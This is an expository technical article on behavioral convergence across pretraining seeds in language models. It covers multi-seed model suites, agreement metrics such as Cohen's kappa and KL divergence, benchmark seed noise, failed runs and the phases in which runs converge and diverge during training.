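# Behavioral Convergence Across Pretraining Seeds in Large Language Models

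## What does it mean to pretrain the same model twice?

Behavioral convergence across pretraining seeds is the degree to which language models behave alike when they are trained by the same procedure but start from different random numbers. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, which start out random and are adjusted by training. If a developer repeats the training with other random numbers, the resulting weights will be different. The two models may or may not get the same test scores, give the same answers or make the same mistakes. Finding out requires at least two full training runs, so it costs at least twice as much as training one model.

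Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The network reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and GPT-style models are trained to predict the next token. After "she takes her tea with milk and", the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and "sugar" might get 0.5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Trott also calls this surprisal in *How a model got its weights*. If "sugar" comes next, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The training software averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that average, and changes all the weights slightly in those directions. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

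BERT, a Google model from 2018, learns a variant of this task in which it predicts hidden tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times, hiding up to 80 tokens in each sequence of 512.

### The recipe and the seed

The recipe is everything that stays fixed between runs: the network's architecture, the dataset, the code, and the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (the size of each step). For the MultiBERTs, the recipe specified a 12-layer network, a corpus of books and English Wikipedia, and two million steps of 256 sequences each. It also specified that the initial weights come from a bell curve with mean 0, standard deviation 0.02 and the tails cut off, but not which numbers the computer would draw from that curve.

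The pretraining seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but repeats exactly when the seed is the same. Here, a "run" means one complete pretraining from one seed, together with the model it produces. The numerical distance between seeds has no meaning, so a run from seed 4 should be no more similar to a run from seed 3 than to one from seed 777.

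A seed usually controls the initial weights and the order of the data. Order matters because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the same batch of legal text changes the model differently at step 100 than at step 100,000.

In some codebases the seed also changes what the training sequences contain. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, describe how this came about in their own runs. Their software shuffles whole documents, joins them end to end and then cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Under one seed a recipe for soup might sit in the same sequence as a court ruling, and under another seed beside a chess column, with the cuts falling in different places. The runs see the same documents but hardly ever the same sequence, which is why van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order". (Trott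 describes these runs as sharing one data order, which is a slip.)

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, changed only the initial weights across ten runs and fed all ten the same data in the same order. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) used eight seeds that changed both the weights and the data order in models with 1.3 billion parameters, then a further set that changed the weights but kept the order fixed. "Different seeds" can therefore refer to a change in one or both, and a comparison between two studies has to account for what each one changed.

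Fixing every seed still does not guarantee an identical rerun. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Pretraining splits sums across many chips, and unless engineers force a fixed order, the partial results can be combined in a different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but every later step builds on them, so two runs of the same code with the same seed can drift apart. Using a different type of chip or a new version of a software library can have the same effect. A comparison of two seeds therefore measures the effect of the seed plus any effect of the hardware, and separating the two requires a control run that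 repeats the same recipe with the same seed.

### Why one run is not enough

Most published findings about language models are based on a single checkpoint, a saved copy of one model's weights. Sellam and colleagues distinguish this *artifact* from the *procedure* that produced it. Suppose a researcher finds that BERT links nurses with women more strongly than a rival model does. This finding applies only to the two checkpoints tested. It doesn't establish that BERT's procedure tends to produce the stronger link, and another run of the same procedure might not produce it.

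Sellam and colleagues formalize the difference between a single run and the recipe that produced it. L(s) is the expected test score of the run with seed s, and θ, the average of L(s) over all possible seeds, describes the recipe. The natural estimate of θ is the mean score of the available runs. A single run is enough to compute this estimate, but the error from the choice of seed is then unknown. When there are several runs, their *Multi-Bootstrap* method provides a margin of error. It repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test questions with replacement, recomputing the mean score each time. The spread of these means reflects the variation from both seeds and questions.

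Few studies pretrain the same model with several seeds because each run takes so much compute. One MultiBERTs run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, and BERT is a small model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one run per configuration in its main experiments because compute was limited. It adds two more seeds per method only for the 3-billion-parameter setting, on which its conclusions most depend. That is a sensible use of a small budget, but it leaves the other settings without a check on variation between seeds.

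The question also matters for safety, because some proposals rely on separately trained models having different faults, so that disagreement between them can serve as a warning. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, mention that estimates of a model's uncertainty can help decide when to seek human oversight, among other uses. They also show that estimating uncertainty from disagreement misses errors that all the models share.

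### The multi-seed suites

A multi-seed suite is a set of models pretrained with the same recipe but different seeds. The MultiBERTs, an early example, are 25 runs of one recipe, but that recipe differs from the original BERT's. Sellam and colleagues could not obtain the exact text Google had used to train the original, so they used a later collection made by the same method. They also used full-length sequences throughout, whereas 90% of the original's training used short ones.

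In the same year, Stanford's Mistral project released ten runs of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, with five seeds at each of two sizes. The medium-sized run from seed 21 has a known fault, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers only the other four seeds at both sizes.

Madaan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter architecture of Llama 2 ten times at Meta, each time on 210 billion tokens, and saved 21 checkpoints per run. This is the largest set of repeated runs at a single size above a billion parameters. As van der Wal and colleagues point out, the checkpoints are still not public, so outsiders can cite the published scores but cannot run new tests on the models.

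PolyPythias is the most thorough of the public suites. It adds 45 runs to five existing ones from Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens, so differences between sizes cannot come from differences in the amount of data. Each run has 154 checkpoints, which let researchers see whether and when two runs diverge. At 160 million parameters there are six extra runs, three that change only the data and three that change only the initial weights. The files that record seed 2's data order were missing from the release, so *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) leaves that seed out.

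Two newer public suites reach larger sizes with fewer seeds. *DataDecide* (2025), built to compare training corpora, covers 25 corpora and 14 model sizes with three seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. It also reports that all three seeds ran to the full 100 billion tokens at 1 billion parameters, but stopped at different points at smaller sizes. Researchers can compare these smaller runs at the same step, but their learning rates at that step may have differed, in which case the runs did not strictly share a recipe.

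The other is Delphi, from the open research community Marin. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used three seeds at each of eleven sizes, from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters. Their November 2026 inventory lists no larger model with three public runs that differ only in the seed. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one checkpoint, mentions "multiple random seeds" but doesn't specify whether they change the weights, the data order or both.

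| Suite | Parameters | Seeds | Tokens per run | What the seed varies | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | about 110 million (BERT-Base) | 25 | about 262 billion, counting repeats | initial weights and data order | all final models; 28 earlier checkpoints for each of 5 runs |
| Mistral GPT-2 (2021) | 124 and 355 million | 5 per size | 400,000 steps on OpenWebText | the training seed | models, with 600 checkpoints per run |
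| Meta's 7B runs (2024) | 7 billion | 10 | 210 billion | initial weights only | scores, no weights |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size | about 300 billion | initial weights, data order and packing; one factor at a time in six extra 160-million runs | 154 checkpoints per run; shuffled data |
| DataDecide (2025) | 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion | 3 | up to 100 billion | initial weights and data order | over 30,000 checkpoints |
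| Delphi (2026) | 11 sizes, 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 per size | 1.2 to 160 billion | the training seed | models and training checkpoints |

The suites with larger models have fewer seeds. Three runs give three pairs to compare, ten give 45 and 25 give 300, so the suites with the largest public models also give the least reliable estimates of how much runs vary. In Delphi, the larger models were also generally trained on more text, so if its larger runs turn out more alike, size or data could be the cause.

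Some public models are close to being repeats. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues list a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models whose labels differ only in the seed, but one has no model card, and they exclude the pair from their main analysis. They also list the Hubble models, whose training texts differ by less than 0.1%. The largest pair in the inventory, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, has 671 billion parameters per model, but the two models share their early training. Similarity between models that branch from the same partly trained network is weak evidence of how similar two models trained separately from scratch would be.

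Researchers must also decide whether to count outlier runs, whose training went visibly wrong, for instance through a sudden rise in loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues drop any PolyPythias run whose loss is clearly above the median for its size, which leaves six of the ten runs at the smallest size and eight of the ten at the largest. They acknowledge that this can reduce the variation they measure. Researchers should drop failed runs when studying how alike healthy runs are, but keep them when predicting what a recipe will produce next time.

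### Three levels of likeness

Two runs can be alike in their average scores, in their answers to individual questions, or in the probabilities behind the answers.

The usual measure for average scores is the seed spread, the standard deviation of a score across runs that differ only in seed. Madaan and colleagues, who call this standard deviation "seed variance", compute it at each of their 21 checkpoints and average the results. A small seed spread means that a new run will probably score about the same as the old ones, though it may get different questions right.

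Two runs that each score 60% on a test of ten questions with four options each can have a per-item agreement, the share of questions on which they choose the same option, anywhere from 20% to 100%. It is 20% if run A answers only questions 1 to 6 correctly and run B only questions 5 to 10, because both are right on questions 5 and 6 and only one is right on each of the other eight. It is 100% if both runs are right on the same six questions and pick the same wrong option on the other four.

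Higher scores narrow the range of possible agreement between two runs. If each run gets 90% of the questions right, the two can miss at most 20% between them, so they must agree on at least 80%.

Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that two runs guessing at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

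Suppose two runs answer a set of four-option questions, and each picks A, B, C and D equally often. If their choices were unrelated, they would match on a quarter of the questions, so chance agreement is 0.25. If they match on 62.5% of the questions, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

Kappa also depends on how often each run picks each letter. Suppose both runs pick A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. They would match by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 52% of questions, and the same observed agreement of 62.5% would give a kappa of only 0.22. This matters for small models, which may pick one option more often than the others on questions they cannot answer.

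Kappa does not correct for knowledge, however. Two runs with 90% accuracy must agree on at least 80% of questions, which gives a kappa of at least 0.73 if the answer letters come up equally often, even if the runs never make the same mistake. To study shared faults, researchers have to look at the questions that both runs get wrong and measure how often they choose the same wrong option. With three equally tempting wrong options, this would happen by chance one time in three.

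Van der Wal and colleagues compute kappa between each run and the run from seed 0, so their figures measure agreement with one reference model, not average agreement across all pairs. They also compute kappa between a run's final checkpoint and its earlier ones, which they call self-consistency.

Below the answers lie the probabilities. A model that gives option A a probability of 0.7 and a model that gives it 0.9 both answer A, but the second is much more confident, and the two would behave differently if a user let them choose at random according to their probabilities. The standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each option it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and it averages these logarithms with the first model's probabilities as weights:

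KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose run P gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and run Q gives them 0.5 each. Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.2355 − 0.1532, or about 0.082 nats. This is the average extra loss per token from predicting with Q when the tokens follow P's distribution. The measure is not symmetric, and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.087 nats.

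If the KL divergence between two runs is exactly zero, their probabilities are identical, and so are their scores and top answers. A small divergence does not guarantee identical scores or answers. If one run gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is under a thousandth of a nat, yet their top answers differ. Runs can also agree on answers while their probabilities differ substantially. Both kinds of mismatch occur most easily on questions where the models are nearly undecided.

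*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) extends this measure to a whole recipe by taking the expected KL divergence per token between two runs drawn from it. The paper estimates this value using five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size and 4,662 tokens of text held out from training.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues start from a group of runs instead of pairs. They combine the runs' predictions into a pool by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each token and rescaling the means to add up to 1. Their *geometric spread* is how far the pool's loss falls below the runs' average loss, and it equals the average KL divergence from the pool to each run. It is a separate measure from the seed spread of test scores. For runs P and Q above, the geometric means are 0.592 and 0.387, which add up to 0.979. Rescaling gives a pool of 0.604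 and 0.396, and the geometric spread is −ln 0.979, or 0.021 nats. If the runs agreed exactly, the geometric means would already add up to 1 and the spread would be zero.

A pool of two runs captures less of the variation than a pool of ten, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the spread by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of runs. For two runs this doubles the spread, here to 0.043 nats per token. They also report the spread per byte of text, while *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* uses tokens. A Pythia token covers about 4.7 bytes in their sample of recent web text, so 0.043 nats per token would be roughly 0.009 nats per byte in their results.

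## Do the runs reach the same capability scores?

On tests with many questions, the runs usually reach the same score to within about a percentage point. The best evidence comes from Meta's ten 7-billion-parameter runs, in which Madaan and colleagues varied only the initial weights. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, the ten finished models averaged 70.1% with a seed spread of 0.12 points, or about 12 of the 10,042 questions.

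The spread was wider on other tests, reaching 1.75 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 2 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect.

| Benchmark | Items | Chance (%) | Mean score (%) | Seed spread, final checkpoint | Seed spread, average of 21 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 10,042 | 25 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| MMLU, cloze form (school and professional subjects) | 14,042 | 25 | 37.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
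| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 50 | 76.9 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| MMLU, standard form | 14,042 | 25 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 33 | 46.7 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 25 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 2,546 | 20 | 23.4 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 1.11 |
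| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 50 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 2.15 |

### Test size and scores near chance

Much of the difference between these tests comes from how many questions they have. On HumanEval, 1.75 points is about three problems out of 164. A run that happens to get two more borderline questions right gains 2 points on COPA, which has 100 questions, but only 0.02 on HellaSwag.

Madaan and colleagues also scored the same runs using a published method that estimates a benchmark's full score from 100 representative questions. On HellaSwag, this raised the average spread across seeds from 0.21 points to 2.06. That is almost exactly the tenfold increase expected from using a hundredth of the questions, if each question contributes independent noise.

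Scores near chance need separate treatment, and MMLU is the clearest case. In its standard form, the prompt lists four options and the model answers with a letter. The cloze form measures the model's loss on the text of each option and counts the option with the lowest loss as its answer. The ten runs averaged 25.9% on the standard form, barely better than guessing, and 37.5% on the cloze form. Evidently, the models could identify some of the correct answers but had not yet learned to give them as letters. These 7B runs stopped at 210 billion tokens. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its standard score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook its cloze score.

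All ten runs therefore scored about the same on standard MMLU, but random guessing would also have produced similar scores. A small spread can also be misleading when scores are near zero. On GSM8k, the spread of 0.52 points is an eighth of the mean score.

Madaan and colleagues found that scoring answers by their probability, rather than as right or wrong, reduces the noise. When two options are nearly tied, a tiny shift in probability can change a right-or-wrong score by a whole question. With probability scoring, the ratio of the mean score to the spread across seeds rose from 46 to 382 on ARC-Challenge and from 608 to 1,921 on HellaSwag. But this ratio can make a test look better than it is. Standard MMLU has a ratio of 52 with right-or-wrong scoring, higher than ARC-Challenge's 46, even though the runs' answers were mostly guesses.

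### From a seed spread to individual questions

Outsiders cannot compare the 7B runs' answers directly without the weights, but the spread across seeds gives a rough estimate of how often two runs differ. Let p be the share of all possible seeds whose run gets a particular question right. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance across seeds on that question is p(1 − p). This is zero when all runs are right or all are wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when half are right.

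Now assume that questions vary independently across seeds. That is, a run that beats the odds on one question is no more or less likely to beat them on another. The variances then add up, and the variance of the score on a test of N questions is

σ² = (mean of p(1 − p)) / N

so N × σ² is an estimate of the mean of p(1 − p). Two runs differ in correctness on a question if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse, and this has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The expected share of questions on which they differ is therefore

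D = 2Nσ²

For HellaSwag, the final spread is 0.12 points, or 0.0012 as a fraction, so D = 2 × 10,042 × 0.0012² = 0.029, or about 3%. The average spread across checkpoints, 0.21 points, gives about 9%. For comparison, two runs that each scored 70.1% but whose results were independent would differ on 42% of the questions.

Applied to the final spreads, the formula implies that two runs differ in correctness on 4% of questions in cloze MMLU, 6% in PIQA, 8% in COPA, 10% in SIQA and 18% in ARC-Challenge. COPA's seed spread is 17 times HellaSwag's, but its implied disagreement is only about three times as large, because most of the gap in spread comes from test length. Two runs that pick different wrong options count as agreeing, so the share of questions with different answers would be higher.

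Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true spread is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured spread. The formula for D squares the spread, so its interval is wider still. For HellaSwag's final checkpoint, that interval is 1.4% to almost 10%, which includes the 9% from the checkpoint average. The drop in spread from 0.21 to 0.12 may therefore be chance rather than a sign that the runs moved closer together at the end of training.

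The independence assumption can also fail in two ways. If some runs are better on all kinds of questions, results on many questions rise and fall together, which widens the spread and makes the formula overstate disagreement. If one run gains on cooking what it loses on sport, the runs' totals stay close and the formula understates disagreement. The 100-question version of HellaSwag offers a check, because trade-offs across thousands of questions would have little effect on the spread in so small a sample. Its spread of 2.06 points gives D = 8.5%, close to the 9% from the full test. The check is rough because the method chooses and weights the questions instead of drawing them at random.

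On standard MMLU, the assumption clearly fails. N × σ² is 0.34 for the final checkpoint and 0.46 for the checkpoint average, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. One likely cause is that runs favor certain answer letters. Suppose D is the correct letter for 27% of the questions and A for 23%. A run that always answered D would score 4 points more than one that always answered A, although neither run's answers would depend on the questions.

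Some tests that require a written answer show a similar pattern. On Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the average spread of 0.87 points over 6,511 items gives 0.49, again above the limit. On TriviaQA, a quiz with 11,313 questions, the formula implies that two runs differ on 46% of the questions, almost as many as two unrelated runs with the same scores. Runs trained on identical text probably share far more trivia knowledge than this implies. A difference that affects a whole run, such as how it formats its answers, would be enough to widen the spread.

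Independent noise on individual questions is less worrying. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that some of it is unavoidable when the combined votes of many runs are calibrated. For an image classifier, this means that of the pictures that 70% of runs label as a dog, about 70% are dogs. The runs must then disagree on uncertain pictures, so their scores on any finite test will vary. The paper also finds that runs differ little in accuracy over the whole population of inputs that the test is drawn from. If this carries over to language models, the best seed's lead on HellaSwag comes mostly from chance on borderline questions, and that seed would have little advantage on a new test of the same kind.

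### Why other studies find less stable scores

*Physics of Language Models* reports much larger differences between seeds. Across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens, scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), by 3 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and by 1 to 3 points on the other tests in that group. The variation reached 9 points on FDA and 8 points on SWDE, which both require a model to extract facts from documents. According to the paper, a 2-point gain in this setting is often due to the seed.

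Part of the contrast with the 7B runs arises because the two studies report variation differently. The 1.3B figures appear to be gaps between the best and worst run, while the 7B figures are standard deviations. Among eight runs, the expected gap is about 2.8 standard deviations. The 7B standard deviation of 0.87 points on ARC-Challenge therefore corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 points, well within the range that *Physics of Language Models* reports. HellaSwag was comparatively stable in both studies.

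The 4-point gap among the 1.3B runs on LAMBADA is harder to attribute to noise. The benchmark has about 5,000 passages, so independent noise could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√5,000, or 0.7 points, and an expected gap of about 2 points between the highest and lowest of eight runs. The larger gap suggests that some of the runs really were better at the task than others.

The shared data order probably doesn't explain why the 7B runs were so close. *Physics of Language Models* repeated its test with a fixed data order and still found substantial variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order separately and together, training five 300-million-parameter models per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both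 did. If the two sources of randomness contributed independently, changing both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs per condition is few, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation.

Two studies from 2026 report steadier averages. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three ordinary 3-billion-parameter runs averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over ten tests. Differences were larger on some individual tests, with the spread across seeds ranging from 0.2 points on PIQA to 1.0 on OpenBookQA, a science test. Each score is a mean over six checkpoints from the second half of training, which smooths out short-lived fluctuations.

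The same three runs differed more on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should prefer the correct sentence in each pair, scoring 79.7%, 80.2% and 81.3%. In the part of the test on words such as "ever" and "any", which are only acceptable in certain contexts, one run scored 58.5% and the other two about 66%. BLiMP has tens of thousands of sentence pairs, so these differences are not due to a small test. But the pairs come from templates, so a run that misjudges one construction will probably get many similar pairs wrong.

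Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, trained 400-million-parameter models on web text cleaned by two methods, ReScraper and UltraX, with five seeds for each. Their Core score averages 22 tests on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ReScraper models averaged 0.154, with a spread of 0.0039 across seeds, and the UltraX models averaged 0.142, with a spread of 0.0036. The worst ReScraper run beat the best UltraX run, so the seed cannot explain this difference.

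Comparing methods with one run each gives weaker evidence. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.005, which is √2 times the spread across seeds. In the main results for this model size, ReScraper beats the best set of hand-written cleaning rules by 0.007 with one run each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Runs | Tokens per run | Tokens per step | Peak learning rate | Reported variation |
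|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, eight seeds | 100 billion | 0.2 million | 0.001 or 0.002 | gaps of 1 to 4 points on most tests, up to 9 on fact extraction |
| 3B, three seeds | 21 billion | 2.1 million | 0.0005 | gap of 0.5 points on a ten-test average |
| 400M, five seeds per corpus | 8.2 billion | 1.0 million | 0.003 | standard deviation of 0.004 on the Core scale |

Batch size is one possible explanation. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of each weight update, which could make two runs differ more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* offers large batches as a reason for its stable results, and the 1.3B runs used less than a tenth as many tokens per step. Learning rate fits the pattern less well, since the 400M runs had the highest peak rate and still produced steady averages. Those runs were also the smallest, so model size cannot be the whole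 explanation either. None of these studies varied batch size or learning rate across seeds with the rest of the recipe fixed, so their separate effects remain unknown.

The choice of benchmark is a better-supported explanation. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how much scores vary when only the initial weights change, when only the data order changes, and between checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks that were noisy in one of these ways tended to be noisy in the others. Across benchmarks, variation among a run's last checkpoints correlated with variation from initial weights (R² of 0.82) and from data order (R² of 0.86). As in the 7B runs, scores varied little on HellaSwag and much more on ARC-Challenge. A developer with only one run can therefore roughly estimate a benchmark's seed spread from that run's last few checkpoints.

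Seed noise obscures small effects the most. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) studied a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary training. With 154-million-parameter models, three runs of the same setup often differed in whether the warm-up saved or wasted training tokens, and results for larger models in the study were also unstable. In the 3B runs, a similar warm-up raised the ten-test average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The two papers measure different benefits, so the contrast doesn't show that scale alone removes the instability.

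### Outlier runs and training maps

A standard deviation describes a group of runs well if their scores form one cluster, but less well if the scores are bimodal or one run has failed. PolyPythias, with 50 runs across five model sizes, is the best public record of how often runs fail.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for failed runs using the final scores on ARC-Easy, LAMBADA, PIQA and SciQ, the four of their eight tests on which every model size beat chance. For each test and size, they flagged any run that scored more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs. Only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters were flagged, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Among the other runs, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were much less so, with a kappa of about 0.5.

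The two-standard-deviation rule can miss failed runs in a group of ten, because a failed run inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. If two runs failed equally badly and the other eight had identical scores, neither failure would be more than two standard deviations from the mean. The loss spikes are therefore useful as additional evidence.

Two outliers in 50 runs is a rate of 4%, but with so few cases the true rate for such recipes could be from about 0.5% to 14%. The ten 7B runs do little to narrow this range. Their HellaSwag scores were close enough to rule out a large outlier, but ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 25%.

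Van der Wal and colleagues drew "training maps" to study how the two outliers went wrong. For each checkpoint, they calculated summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, without using any test scores. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which represents a sequence of measurements as movement between unobserved states. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, numbered 0 to 4, and a run's training map is its route through them.

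Healthy runs moved through the states in order, and runs of the same size usually changed state at similar steps. The two outliers entered state 2 too early and skipped the transition to state 3, during which the weights of healthy runs become smaller and less varied. They jumped to state 4 instead, and later fell back to earlier states as their test scores dropped sharply. Their weights had diverged from the usual pattern long before the scores fell.

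Van der Wal and colleagues then tested whether the maps predict final performance. They counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and fitted a linear regression from these counts to the run's average score. The counts explained 99% of the variance at 410 million parameters (R² = 0.99), but only 3% at 160 million, where no run failed. The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a regression with ten runs and five counts would give an R² of about 0.4 on average even on random data, and much of the variance at 410 million parameters comes from seed 4 alone. The maps can distinguish a failed run from the others, but there is little evidence that they can rank the runs that didn't fail.

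The method can transfer between model sizes. Hidden Markov models fitted to the runs with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters also produced maps of the 410-million runs that explained at least 96% of the variance in their scores, though the model from the 14-million runs explained only 18%. A developer could fit the hidden Markov model to cheap runs and use it to map an expensive one, but would still need to complete most of the expensive run. When van der Wal and colleagues used only the early part of a run's map, the predictions failed, and they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) for a reliable prediction.

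## Do equally good runs give the same answers and predictions?

Runs with nearly equal scores still give different answers to many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked kappa between each PolyPythias run and the seed 0 run on ARC-Easy and SciQ, two multiple-choice science tests. Kappa rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended. In the earlier four-option example, a kappa of 0.5 meant matching answers on 62.5% of the questions.

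Some of the agreement can be shared mistakes. Suppose two such runs, which match on 62.5% of the questions, each score 50%. They can both be right on at most half of the questions, so they must choose the same wrong answer on at least 12.5%.

### Why agreement peaks early

The runs agreed most at step 1,000, when they had processed less than 1% of their training text and their accuracy had only begun to rise. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this is because all the runs started out with the same wrong answers.

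The scoring method makes this plausible. A run's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability, as in the cloze form of MMLU. A model that has learned little except which words are common will favor options made of common words, regardless of the question. If the question is which gas plants absorb, it may score "air" above "carbon dioxide" because "air" is a short, common word. All the runs train on the same documents, so they learn the same word frequencies and favor the same options. Kappa doesn't remove this agreement, because the option with the most common words can appear under any letter.

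The runs' later behavior supports this explanation. At step 1,000, a run's answers agreed more with those of another seed at the same step (kappa of about 0.7) than with its own final answers (about 0.5). The runs therefore later changed many of the answers they had shared.

After step 10,000, each run's answers moved steadily closer to its final ones, but agreement between runs with different seeds stayed near 0.5. At the end of training, a run's answers matched those of a run with another seed about as well as they matched those of its own checkpoint from step 10,000. By this measure, changing the seed affected the answers about as much as the last 93% of training did.

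*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that nine PolyPythias runs with 160 million parameters all learned to copy a repeated name before they learned when not to. Three of the runs differed in the whole seed, three only in the data and three only in the initial weights. On test prompts that mentioned one name twice, accuracy at the lowest point of training averaged 27.7%, well below chance, and ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% across runs. Replacing the second mention with a different name shifted all nine runs toward the right answer, so the repetition must have contributed to the mistake.

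### Four phases in the distance between runs

Multiple-choice answers record only which option ranked highest. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared the full predictions. For each PolyPythias size, they estimated the expected KL divergence from the ten pairs formed by seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They used 4,662 held-out tokens from the Pile, the runs' training corpus, and repeated the measurement at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128,000.

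The distance between the runs went through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Text read by the end of the phase | Distance between seeds | Main change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | 34 million tokens | almost constant | hardly any; all tokens stay about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 0.5 billion tokens | falls steeply | runs learn how common each token is |
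| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4 billion tokens | rises steeply | runs begin to use the context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | about 300 billion tokens | falls slowly in larger models, levels off in the smallest | runs make better use of long contexts |

An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The random initial weights add a little noise that differs between seeds, so the divergence starts above zero. The learning rate starts tiny, and the first 16 steps barely change the predictions.

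The easiest improvement early in training is to give common tokens more probability, regardless of context. All the runs can reach nearly the same solution because they are trained on text with the same token frequencies. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times, with different initial weights and data orders. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens that the models produced were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first".

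From step 256, the PolyPythias runs begin to use the preceding words. A run can improve by learning that "of" often precedes "the", that a question usually ends in a question mark, or many other regularities. The rise in divergence suggests that different seeds learn different regularities first or weight them differently. The general order of learning is still similar. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, the models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, and then the statistics of three-, four- and five-word sequences.

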